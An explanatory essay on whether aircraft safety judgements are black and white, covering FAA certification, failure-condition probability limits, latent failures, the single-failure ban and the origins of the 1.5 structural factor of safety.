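# Are safety-critical engineering judgements black and white? Trade-offs in aircraft design

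## What aircraft safety rules decide and what they leave to judgement

Aircraft certification is the process by which a government regulator decides whether an aircraft's design meets the safety rules. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in the European Union. The engineers who make safety judgements spend much of their time on trade-offs, choices in which more of one good (strength, say) means less of another (low weight). Yet people in the industry often speak of safety as something nobody compromises on, because passengers cannot inspect an airliner and one crash can kill hundreds of people. On that view, safety judgements are black and white, and a design is either safe or unsafe. How well this view fits depends on the part of the engineering work being considered.

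### Who designs, approves and operates an airliner

In *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, the Boeing engineer Benjamin Cosgrove described air transport in the 1990s as a system of three independent parties: the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator. He wrote that the system fails if any of them does its job badly. The manufacturer designs and builds the aircraft and corrects faults that show up in service. Before it can carry passengers, the airline must satisfy the FAA that it has trained its crews and set up proper maintenance. The regulator writes the rules, checks designs against them and oversees the other two parties. It can also order changes to aircraft already in service.

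A type certificate is the regulator's approval of a design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases, from a first briefing to approval of the factory. Early on, the FAA sets the "certification basis", the rules that the particular design must meet. The manufacturer then drafts a plan for each regulation, stating which tests, analyses or inspections it will use, and the FAA judges whether those methods are sound. Ground and flight tests follow, and FAA staff inspect the prototypes. Permission to operate an aircraft comes from a separate airworthiness certificate, as the textbook *Airworthiness* explains.

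eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, part of the US federal regulations, sets the legal conditions for approving an aircraft design. The applicant must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement and sign a statement saying so. The FAA must then find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other features make up for any it misses and give an equivalent level of safety. The FAA must also find that, for the aircraft's category, "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe", so compliance alone is not enough.

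A design can comply with the rules without being safe. One reason is that the applicable rules are normally those in force on the day the manufacturer applied, and an application for a large airliner stays valid for five years. Cosgrove complained that when an aircraft crashes 20 years later, critics may fault the design for falling short of present-day standards. New technology causes a different problem, because nobody wrote the existing rules with it in mind. For a novel feature, the FAA can write "special conditions", extra requirements meant to make the design as safe as the ordinary rules require. *Challenge of Unfailing Safety* (Bruce DeCleene, 2024), a set of slides by a senior FAA official, lists compliance and safety as separate duties of the company.

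### Rules, guidance and the vocabulary of failure

Manufacturers must comply with a regulation, but they need not follow the regulator's guidance on how to meet it. Section 25.1309, the general rule for equipment and systems on large airliners, is an example. The FAA published an amended version in the Federal Register (2024) on 27 August 2024, and three days later it issued an advisory circular on how to comply, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular lacks the force of law, so a manufacturer may propose another method. The FAA may also ask for more evidence where following the circular would not secure compliance. The agency describes its guidance as a supplement to "engineering and operational judgment", which it treats as the basis of any showing of compliance.

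Much of that judgement goes into classifying failures. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. The FAA sorts these conditions into five classes by the severity of their effects: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The boundaries between the lower classes are less precise. A major failure condition involves a "significant" reduction in safety margins and a hazardous one a "large" reduction, but no formula determines where "significant" ends and "large" begins. The worse the class, the rarer the manufacturer must show the condition to be. For catastrophic conditions, the customary limit is one in a billion per flight hour.

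In aircraft safety, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists several other technical uses of the word, including the probability of an unwanted event alone and its "expectation value", which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 200 deaths has an expectation value of 0.2 deaths.

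Engineers guard against failure partly through margins and redundancy. A margin is spare capacity beyond what anyone expects the aircraft to need. When engineers express it as a ratio, they call it a factor of safety. A bridge with a factor of 2 should carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Redundancy means having more than one independent way of doing a job, such as several hydraulic systems, any of which can keep essential functions going. Two systems are not independent if a single event could knock out both, and the FAA treats the loss of both in that case as a single failure.

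The circular uses that definition in its closest thing to a black-and-white requirement. Designers must assume that any single component or connection can fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and no such failure may be catastrophic. This is a fixed limit that the manufacturer must meet whatever it costs in a particular case. But the FAA still had to decide where it applies. For instance, it excludes some failures of escape slides and emergency lighting, because evacuations differ too much for anyone to calculate the probabilities. For that equipment, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

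### Why the manufacturer's own engineers make many of the findings

The FAA appoints engineers who work for the manufacturer, called designees, to check compliance on its behalf instead of checking every drawing and calculation itself. Congress first authorised this practice in the 1920s. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes designees as people who typically have 15 to 20 years' experience, hold key technical posts and work on the very aircraft they assess. The manufacturer pays them, but the FAA selects them, usually from the manufacturer's nominees, then trains them and oversees their work.

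Money partly explains the delegation, since designees cost the regulator little, but Downer thought knowledge mattered more. Judging a new flight computer takes the familiarity that comes from helping to build it, which a visiting official cannot get from documents. He cited a 1989 internal FAA review, which found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its own staff did not know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees per FAA certification staff member rose from about 3 to 11.

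Downer concluded that the FAA had come to assess the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft themselves. His figures don't fully support that conclusion, because they measure how much work was delegated but not how good the findings were. The figures are also old. The FAA has since moved much of the work from individual designees to units within the manufacturers, and the arrangement drew heavy criticism after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. But the people best able to judge a design still often work for the company that wants it approved, which is the difficulty Downer identified.

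### Four questions in one phrase

The question of whether safety judgements are black and white contains at least four separate questions. One of the simpler certification tests, which Downer examined in detail, shows how they differ. Before the FAA approves a new jet engine, testers run it at high speed and fire dead birds into it from a cannon.

Whether an engine meets a stated rule is close to a black-and-white judgement. For bird-strike tests, the FAA sets the number of birds, their mass and their speed. In the test Downer described, the speed was 200 knots, roughly that of an airliner at take-off and landing. Once those terms are fixed, the engine either passes or fails, and a failure can't be excused because a stronger engine would cost more.

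Critics of the 200-knot bird-strike test for engines argued for a higher speed, since aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots below 10,000 feet and often strike birds at more than 200. The FAA replied in 1998 that a faster bird would make the test easier, because at 200 knots the fan blade absorbs the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Air Line Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this. Whether an engine passes the test cannot settle what speed the test should use.

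In a bird-strike test, the birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, and engineers have to judge where that is. On most modern engines it is the leading edge of the fan blade, but in some designs it may be the root of the blade or the tip of its trailing edge. Engines are too expensive to destroy in large numbers, so this choice matters a great deal. If the engineers choose badly, an engine can pass the test and still have a weak point that was never struck.

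The FAA sets the conditions, the manufacturer's specialists understand the blades best, and pilots and passengers bear the consequences. The *FAA Product Certification Process* calls for the agency and the applicant to agree in advance on how staff will escalate disputes to leaders on both sides. This process establishes who makes the final decision, but that decision can still be wrong.

A person can consistently hold that the first question has a yes-or-no answer and the other three do not. Much of the disagreement over the title question arises because some people have one of these four questions in mind and others have another.

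### Two senses of "safe"

The word "safe" is ambiguous. In his encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering*, the Swedish philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes absolute safety, the certainty that no harm will occur, from relative safety, which means that harm is unlikely but still possible. Engineers can achieve only relative safety. Hansson thinks this ambiguity is a common cause of misunderstanding between experts and the public.

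Treating safety as all or nothing may not be mainly the public's mistake. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) found that people often use "safe" in the comparative in everyday language, as in "safer", which counts against reading it as an all-or-nothing word. Some professionals do hold the absolute view. In *On Acceptable Risk*, Manuele and Main described a course where workplace safety practitioners insisted that zero risk was the legitimate goal, and the instructor could not persuade them otherwise. Another group of practitioners overwhelmingly called the risk allowed by NASA's requirement of no more than one lost crew in 10,000 missions unacceptable, yet could not agree to recommend an end to spaceflight.

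The best-known statement of the relative sense of safety is in William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. Lowrance argued that nothing is wholly free of risk, so there are degrees of safety, and calling a thing safe means judging its risks acceptable. *Public safety*, Harold Davis's editorial in the September 1976 issue of *Physics Today*, drew the implication that scientists and engineers can only estimate the risk, and that the public or its representatives should decide whether to accept it.

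The division is useful, but it is less clean in practice than on paper. Whoever chooses the speed of the bird shapes the estimate that the public's representatives will receive. The estimates also differ in quality. In *Analysing Safety*, Niklas Möller (2005) objected to defining safety as low risk, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate based on incomplete knowledge. Few engineers would call two components equally safe if they had the same calculated failure rate but one figure came from thirty years of service and the other from a model that nobody had checked.

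### The case for each answer

In *Trade-offs and Taboos*, an article in the winter 2019–2020 issue of *HindSight*, the magazine of the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, Jean Pariès argued directly against seeing safety as black and white. Pariès had worked in French air safety regulation and led the technical investigation of the 1992 crash at Mont Sainte-Odile. He wrote that executives like to announce that they never compromise on safety, but that this slogan does not match reality. If safety were the absolute priority, we would ground the aeroplanes. We fly because we have weighed the usefulness of flying against a risk that we cannot reduce to zero.

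Pariès found that people make this compromise at every level of the work, not just once for society as a whole. A controller who sends an aircraft around for another approach at a busy hour, to preserve the required separation, accepts one risk to reduce another. Innovation tends to raise risk in the short term and lower it later, and he noted that accidents became more frequent for a while with almost every new generation of aircraft. Organisations that deny making such trade-offs still make them, but without examining them, and small concessions can then add up to something that nobody would have accepted in one step. Cosgrove's account of design supports his main point, since manufacturers ran trade-off studies that included safety alongside weight, cost and operating economics.

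The best argument for fixed limits is that there is not always time to weigh safety against other things. In DNV's 2015 article *Safety is our Top Priority?*, a safety specialist at the risk-management company observed that a designer can balance safety against other things, but a pilot about to take off cannot. The pilot needs a checklist, and the aircraft stays on the ground unless every item is complete. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, defended fixed limits even where there is plenty of time to calculate.

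In Hansson's example, a shipbuilder has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts put the chance of its sinking at almost nothing and work out that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved, money that could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson held that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and it is hard to see how any calculation could correct for its own possible errors. The FAA's rule on single failures fits the same reasoning. A designer's confidence that a part will never break does not excuse a design in which the break would be catastrophic.

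Pariès would not necessarily object to the lifeboats. He too wanted organisations to protect "bottom lines" that no trade-off may cross, so he and Hansson disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ on how much of the design work such limits can cover. Hansson argues that the shipbuilder should carry lifeboats, but she still has to decide how strong to build them and how many spares to carry, and each addition takes weight and money that she could have used on the hull.

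## How safe is safe enough: the one-in-a-billion target

Section 25.1309 combines a sliding scale, on which worse failure conditions must be rarer, with the fixed ban on catastrophic single failures. To use the scale, a manufacturer's engineers list the failure conditions, class each one by severity and work out whether it is rare enough for its class, which is the only step that involves much arithmetic.

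### Listing and classing the failures

The list comes from a functional hazard assessment, a systematic review of what each system does and what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly. Engineers start this review early in the project and update it as the design develops. In its 2022 draft of the guidance, the FAA advised them to look at three levels. For the aircraft as a whole, they consider the loss of a function such as braking, regardless of how the design provides it. For each system, they examine the actual design, often by tracing what happens when each part fails. For individual equipment, they look for items that are dangerous in themselves, such as pressure bottles.

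A complicated system can have a short list of possible failures. Software that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind, may be hard to understand, but the FAA could sum up its failures as false alerts, misleading information and the loss of any prediction. Interactions between systems are harder to list. Several conditions that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together, and engineers will not calculate the probability of a combination they did not think of.

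The next step is to class each condition by its effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the circular that accompanies the 2024 rule, pairs each class with a permitted probability.

| Class | Typical effects | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
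| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

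The words in the third column have the force of law, but the FAA describes the numbers in the fourth as guidelines. Meeting them is some evidence that a design complies, but not necessarily enough. Under the regulations, an "extremely improbable" condition is one nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. A "remote" one may occur several times across a fleet, though not to every aircraft in it.

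The boundary between hazardous and catastrophic matters most, because a condition that crosses it faces a limit 100 times stricter. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA declined in its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), citing long-standing practice and the matching European guidance. In 2022, the FAA had suggested that the "small number" of deaths in the hazardous class should mean one, but it dropped the idea after Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers called it too restrictive. The FAA reasoned that engineers can hardly estimate whether a failure would kill one person or several, and said it would keep accepting assessments that vary with the size of the aircraft and the fleet. But the circular still defines "multiple fatalities" as two or more, so a failure likely to kill two passengers could fit either class.

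Once a condition has a class, engineers estimate its average probability per flight hour. This is the number of times they expect it to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, they usually calculate the probability for one flight of typical length and divide by its duration. The limits are approximate. The FAA treats a result of up to three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion, and it may accept a larger excess in a particular case, because many details of the method can change such a small figure.

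### Where one in a billion came from

The figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. The FAA set out their reasoning in the 2022 draft:

1. A severe accident happened about once in every million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 per cent of those accidents were due to the aircraft's systems, so all system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
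3. An aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, so each may have a hundredth of that allowance.

In figures, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

At first, for Concorde, the regulators set only a total for all catastrophic conditions, one in 10 million hours, and no limit for each individual condition. Adding up every hazard to check the sum against that total proved onerous and somewhat impractical, so they assumed 100 conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the result in its first circular on the subject, in 1982.

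Only the first two premises describe the world, and the second was a rough estimate. If the regulators had attributed 20 per cent of accidents to systems, the same reasoning would have given a limit of two in a billion. The figure of 100 was an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, their combined risk would be three times the intended total, but each condition would still pass. Regulators also chose to divide the risk equally. They could have allowed more risk where prevention was expensive and less where it was cheap, but equal shares have the practical advantage that the engineers on one system need not know everyone else's totals.

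The regulators' biggest choice was to start from the existing accident rate. The accident record is not evidence that a rate of one in a million hours was acceptable, or that systems should go on causing a tenth of all accidents. The regulators could have demanded that new systems be ten times safer than old ones. In 1982 the FAA aimed only to keep the chance of a catastrophic accident from rising as designers gave aircraft more systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

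The FAA has kept the Concorde values ever since. It argues that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, and that argument doesn't depend on whether 100 was the right count. It is a better argument than the original derivation, but it supports the whole method, not the specific number. Designers who aimed at one in a billion also duplicated systems, kept them apart and fitted warnings, so we can't tell from the service record how much less safe aircraft would have been with a limit of one in 100 million.

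### What the limit means for a fleet

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. Together they fly 1,000 × 3,000 × 25 = 75 million hours. If a catastrophic condition occurs at exactly the limiting rate, the expected number of losses is 75 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.075. The chance that the condition ever destroys an aircraft is therefore about 7 per cent, which fits the legal wording well enough.

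With 100 conditions at the limit, the fleet's expected losses from system failures would be 7.5, and its chance of having none would be less than one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that every condition is as likely as the FAA allows, so it isn't a forecast. A condition calculated at one in 100 billion also complies and adds almost nothing to the total. Where engineers cannot check important data or assumptions, the FAA's draft guidance told them to build extra caution into the analysis or the design, which should make the real probability lower than the calculated one. The FAA wrote in the same draft that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

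The limit applies to the calculated probability of each condition, not to the number of accidents. The FAA considers it unfeasible to quantify pilots' mistakes, and the analysis may assume that mechanics carry out reasonable tasks correctly. It also excludes sabotage. A fleet could therefore lose more aircraft than the calculation allows, even if every figure in it were right. It is also unclear whether anyone can verify figures this small. If experience with aircraft in service shows that a condition can occur, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough to classify it as "extremely improbable".

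As a fleet grows, a failure condition can also meet the numerical guideline without fitting the legal wording. If the manufacturer sold 10,000 aircraft instead of 1,000, one condition at the limit would produce 0.75 expected losses and would be slightly more likely than not to occur. It would still meet the guideline, but one could hardly say that nobody expects it to happen. In the 2022 draft, the FAA responded to this concern by saying that the caution in properly performed assessments more than made up for fleet growth. In the final circular, the FAA omits that sentence and asks each manufacturer for a "sufficiently conservative showing" that covers the whole life of its own aircraft type.

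### The ban on catastrophic single failures

An engineer might calculate that a certain bolt will break once in 10 billion flight hours, which is ten times better than the one-in-a-billion guideline. The design is still unacceptable if the break would bring down the aircraft, because a separate requirement bans any single failure that would do so.

The arithmetic of redundancy helps explain why. Suppose two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. The chance of that is one in 10 billion, the same as for the bolt. If the engineer has underestimated one part's failure rate by a factor of 100, the second part must still fail before there is an accident, whereas the bolt has no backup. The estimates for the two parts are also much easier to support, because parts that fail once in 100,000 hours fail often enough for engineers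 to count the failures.

According to the FAA's December 2022 proposal, *System Safety Assessments*, the agency added the ban on catastrophic single failures to section 25.1309 in 1965 and accidentally removed it in a 1970 amendment. That amendment did ban such failures in flight controls, and the FAA banned them in engine installations in 1977. For other systems, the ban survived in guidance and industry practice until the FAA restored it to the general rule in 2024. Manufacturers kept designing to it for 54 years without an explicit general requirement, which suggests that they considered it sound engineering and not just a legal burden.

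Section 25.302, a new FAA rule in 2024, covers system failures that change the loads on an aircraft's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and Transport Canada asked the FAA to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing opposed the exclusion. The FAA refused the request, saying that it had long declined to accept any single failure as extremely improbable and that excluding such failures would reduce safety. The European version does not explicitly mention single failures, so the two rules still differ on this point.

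The ban has exceptions, but a low calculated probability is not enough to justify one. The FAA may set a failure aside if it agrees that the failure is so physically implausible that it will never happen, or if the failure would be catastrophic only in operating or environmental conditions that are themselves extremely remote. For the main structure of the landing gear, a manufacturer may rely on evidence that the part tolerates damage and fatigue. Separate rules cover bursting engine rotors and jammed flight controls. For jams, the FAA explained that manufacturers have no practical way to calculate the probabilities.

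### The dispute over latent failures

The reasoning about two independent parts holds only if both must fail in the same hour. If the first failure is latent, meaning that nobody notices it when it happens, the aircraft may fly for months with only one part left. In May 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, the device that turns an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. A short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and 223 people died. The FAA later ordered a third lock for the reverser, so that the same accident would take three failures instead of two.

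A design with this weakness can still meet the one-in-a-billion guideline. Suppose a protective valve has failed unnoticed on one aircraft in 1,000, and a second failure, which would then be catastrophic, occurs once in a million hours. Across the fleet, the probability of a catastrophe is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion per hour. But on an aircraft with the failed valve it is one in a million per hour, 1,000 times the guideline. The FAA calls the first figure the average risk and the second the specific risk. Until 2024, section 25.1309 dealt only with average risk. By then the agency had found several latent failures in service that could have ended in disaster, including a faulty fire-extinguisher switch that would have mattered only if an engine caught fire.

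Several working groups advising the FAA had proposed inconsistent limits on latent failures. In 2006 the agency gave the job to a single group, which reported in May 2010. It concentrated on catastrophes caused by only two failures, one of them latent. The group recommended that the probability of the latent failure being present should be "on the order of" 1 in 1,000 or less. With that failure present, the probability of the catastrophe should be remote, or about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

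Both limits came from what manufacturers could already do. The group looked at existing safety analyses, in which latent failures hardly ever had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of arising between inspections. It chose "remote" for the second limit because typical components were about that reliable, and a stricter figure might have forced manufacturers to redesign systems with acceptable safety records. The FAA and Transport Canada dissented only on the words "on the order of", which they thought would defeat the purpose of a clear limit.

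The European regulator put the group's recommendations into its own rules in January 2020. The FAA's proposal, published almost three years later, went further. It applied the 1-in-1,000 limit to every "significant" latent failure, meaning any that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, however many other failures that condition needed. Manufacturers would have to eliminate such failures where practical and otherwise keep them within the limit. To check the limit, an engineer multiplies the part's failure rate by the longest time between inspections, so a part that fails once in a million hours would need an inspection at least every 1,000 hours.

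Even then, the FAA would have accepted a longer interval between inspections in some cases. Frequent inspections might require mechanics to do complex work beside the runway instead of in a workshop, and the mechanics might damage or misassemble something. A longer interval would make the latent failure more likely to be present, but it would reduce maintenance errors.

The avionics maker Garmin objected that the general limit did not depend on how many further failures it would take to cause an accident. A latent failure that mattered only in combination with four others would face the same limit as one that left the aircraft a single failure from disaster. Garmin asked the FAA to move the number into guidance. Bombardier and the Canadian and Brazilian regulators wanted the general limit removed to match the European rule, and the European regulator asked the FAA to explain the difference.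 Boeing, Gulfstream and two industry associations proposed criteria based on the severity and probability of the outcome.

In the final rule, the FAA moved the general limit out of the rule and into the circular, as one possible way to comply. Manufacturers must still eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and otherwise minimise the time they go unnoticed. At Garmin's request, the FAA added an exclusion that the European rule lacks, under which the duty does not apply if the system would meet the ordinary probability limits and the ban on single failures even with the latent failure already present. The FAA also added to the circular the approach that Boeing and the associations had suggested, but only for catastrophic conditions.

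For catastrophes that need only two failures, the FAA held firm. The manufacturer must show that:

- adding further protection is impractical;
- the catastrophe is remote once the latent failure has occurred; and
- the latent failures that could combine with any one further failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The last figure is stated without "on the order of", as the FAA and Transport Canada had wanted in 2010. It is also the only numerical probability in section 25.1309 itself.

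The one-in-a-billion guideline applies as well as these limits, which creates a trade-off. A latent failure at 1 in 1,000 and a second failure at 1 in 100,000 per hour together give 1 in 100 million per hour, which is ten times too high. A manufacturer that wants the longest permitted interval between inspections must therefore make the second part ten times more reliable than "remote" requires. If it can't, it must cut the probability of the latent failure to 1 in 10,000, for example by inspecting ten times as often.

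The FAA said it dropped the general limit mainly because the 2010 report had recommended a number only for the two-failure case, and because separate American and European requirements would burden manufacturers who had to satisfy both. Neither reason shows that the limit would have failed to improve safety, and in 2022 the agency had called it "a necessary safety measure". Garmin's exclusion is easier to defend, because a system that stays within the limits with a part already failed does not depend on anyone finding that failure. The harder cases are systems that do depend on the part but would need at least two further failures before a catastrophe. For those systems, the FAA replaced the numerical limit with a judgement about what is practical.

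The final rule also gave more legal weight to the inspections on which these calculations depend. The manufacturer must now include in the aircraft's mandatory limitations any inspection needed to keep a failure condition within its limit. To show why this mattered, the FAA cited the Alaska Airlines crash of January 2000, in which 88 people died after a poorly lubricated part of the tail's control mechanism wore out. Boeing, Garmin and others wanted the requirement to apply only to hazardous and catastrophic conditions. The FAA refused, because a major condition can also depend on a mechanic finding a latent failure in time.

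## Weighing strength against weight and cost

The probability limits in section 25.1309 apply to an aircraft's systems. Engineers design the wings and fuselage mainly to a fixed factor of safety. They can usually make a part stronger by adding material, but the aircraft must then carry that material on every flight.

### What a kilogram costs

Engineers estimate the fuel cost of weight with the Breguet range equation, named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet. For a jet in steady cruise, it is:

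R = (V ÷ c) × (L/D) × ln(W₁ ÷ W₂)

Here R is the distance flown, V is the speed, and W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, the lift the aircraft gets for each unit of drag. The specific fuel consumption, c, is the weight of fuel burned per second for each unit of thrust.

Consider a 3,000 km flight at 230 metres per second, with a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 and a specific fuel consumption of 0.00015 per second. Rearranging the equation gives:

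W₁ ÷ W₂ = exp[(3,000,000 × 0.00015) ÷ (230 × 17)] = exp(0.115) = 1.12

Each kilogram still on board at landing therefore requires about 0.12 kg of fuel. An extra 100 kg of structure adds about 12 kg of fuel per flight, or about 300 tonnes over 25,000 flights (1,000 a year for 25 years). On a 12,000 km flight, each kilogram requires 0.58 kg of fuel, almost five times as much for four times the distance, because the aircraft also burns fuel to carry fuel. These figures are rough because the equation leaves out take-off, climb and reserves.

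This calculation applies to an aircraft that already exists. Extra weight costs more while engineers are still designing an aircraft, because a heavier one needs a stronger wing, sturdier landing gear, larger engines and more fuel, all of which add weight. Suppose the payload stays the same and every extra kilogram at take-off requires another 0.8 kg of structure, engine and fuel. Adding one kilogram then increases the take-off weight by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 kg.

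*Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a US Air Force report, calls this multiplier the weight growth factor and puts it at about five for bombers and transports and about two for fighters. In one fighter study, strengthening the structure added 338 pounds to its weight and 591 pounds to that of the whole aircraft, a growth factor of 1.75.

Removing weight late in a project is expensive. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, put the cost per pound at $10,000 for the Apollo Lunar Module and $50,000 for the Space Shuttle. Airliners are cheaper to change, but their designers also have good reason to question every kilogram early. *Flight Load Factors* (1941), a US government report for pilots, pointed out that strength takes up weight that could have been payload, and asked which design load was the lowest "consistent with safety".

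### How 1.5 became the rule

The limit load is the highest load structural engineers expect in service, and the structure must bear it without harmful permanent bending. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by the factor of safety, which US rules set at 1.5 unless they specify otherwise. The structure must hold the ultimate load for at least three seconds without breaking. For a large airliner pulling out of a dive, a typical limit load is 2.5 g, or two and a half times the aircraft's weight, so the ultimate load is 3.75 g.

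In the 1920s, American rules gave only the load at which an aircraft might break, which engineers assumed was about twice what a pilot would ever reach. Muller and Schmid recount that in flight tests in 1924, the Army pilot James Doolittle reached 7.8 g in a fighter designed for 8.5 g, a margin of 9 per cent instead of the assumed 100 per cent or so. The Army then raised the design load for fighters to 12 g.

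Around 1930, tests on another fighter found tail loads of about two-thirds of the design values. One report on these tests assumed that the factor of safety should be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. A second report assumed a factor of 1.5 and cited the same data as support for it. The data could not show what the factor should be, because each report had assumed a value from the start.

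The US Army Air Corps applied a factor of 1.5 to tail loads in 1930 and made it a general requirement in March 1934. The civil authorities adopted it the same year. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' structural specification, later described the figure as "an opinion" about what was representative of flying in service. Aircraft were regularly reaching two-thirds of their design loads without damage, and two-thirds of the breaking load corresponds to a factor of 1.5.

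F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, preferred a safety factor of 1.5 over one of 2 because it allowed higher limit loads. If an aircraft breaks at 6 g, a factor of 2 restricts its pilot to 3 g, while a factor of 1.5 allows 4 g. The lower factor let pilots fly existing aircraft closer to the breaking point without making the aircraft weaker.

*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a history by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, rejects the popular story that the 1.5 safety factor came from the properties of aluminium. In the story, the figure comes from a 1930s alloy that broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which it began to deform permanently. But the Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tails before it began using that alloy, and the ratio for a steel then common in aircraft was about 1.3. Shanley also doubted that permanent deformation justified the figure,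 partly because parts under compression fail by buckling.

The safety factor of 1.5 was partly a convention, but engineers did not pick it at random. Modlin and Zipay say that nobody could support it statistically at the time. Muller and Schmid thought it was rational because it matched measured flight loads, but arbitrary because nobody knew exactly which uncertainties it covered.

Ebner (1957) reported in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* that Britain used a safety factor of 2.0 until 1936 and that Germany settled on 1.8. A higher factor did not always mean a stronger aircraft, because the required strength also depended on the limit load. For very heavy aircraft, the German rules multiplied a limit load of 2.0 g by 1.8, which gives 3.6 g, while the American rules multiplied 2.5 g by 1.5, which gives 3.75 g.

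### What the margin covers and what a smaller one would save

Engineers still disagree about the purpose of the factor. Ebner thought it covered errors in the assumed loads and the stress calculations, variation in materials, and imperfect manufacture. Zipay and colleagues give a much narrower list: loads above the limit, excessive bending under those loads, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say the factor does not cover mistakes in analysis, weak material or wrongly drilled holes, and that it would save an aircraft with such a defect only by luck.

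Both lists are right, because Ebner's describes what the factor can do physically and the one from Zipay and colleagues describes how engineers should use it. Spare strength can make up for a wrongly drilled hole just as it can for a violent gust. But if the analyst, the metal supplier and the factory each count on the same 50 per cent, together they may use it up before the aircraft meets a storm.

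Aircraft sometimes exceed their limit loads, and Zipay and colleagues cite two cases. In 1979 a Boeing 727 fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and landed with serious damage but no deaths. In 1966 turbulence far beyond the design limit broke up a Boeing 707 near Mount Fuji. A larger safety factor would protect against more such events, but every aircraft would carry the extra weight on every flight, and very few will ever need the extra strength.

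A smaller safety factor would save less weight than one might expect. Zipay and colleagues, using a formula based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, estimate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would cut structural weight by 4 per cent, and lowering it to 1.25 would cut 10.5 per cent. Muller and Schmid, drawing on a 1954 study of three types of military aircraft, put the savings at 2.5 and 5 per cent. The savings are small because the size of many parts does not depend on the factor. In one fighter's wing, the skins that carried most of the bending made up only about 40 per cent of the weight, and much of the rest was flaps, actuators and seals. A long service life can also require some of the metal that a lower factor would remove.

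NASA accepted a safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft, mainly to save weight. The figure came from a study for the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane. That study paired it with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA programmes later kept the 1.4 and dropped the 1.1. According to Zipay and colleagues, NASA made up for the lower factor by controlling loads, for example by updating the flight software on launch day to suit the winds. An airline that flies its aircraft several times a day in ordinary weather has much less control over the loads on them.

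### Two tests that fell just short

To show that an airliner meets the 1.5 requirement, a manufacturer fixes a complete airframe in a rig and bends it until it reaches the ultimate load. A stronger wing would pass more easily, but it would add weight that the rule does not require. In 1995, the wings of the original Boeing 777 broke at 1.54 times the limit load, less than 3 per cent above the target. Designers who aim for such a small margin need to predict very accurately when a wing will break.

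In February 2006, both wings of an Airbus A380 test airframe cracked at the same time between the engines, with the tips bent up more than 24 feet. They had held the limit load but failed before reaching the ultimate load. FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture* put the failure at 1.45 times the limit load, about 3 per cent short of the ultimate load. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) suggested that earlier efforts to save weight might have left no margin for error in the test.

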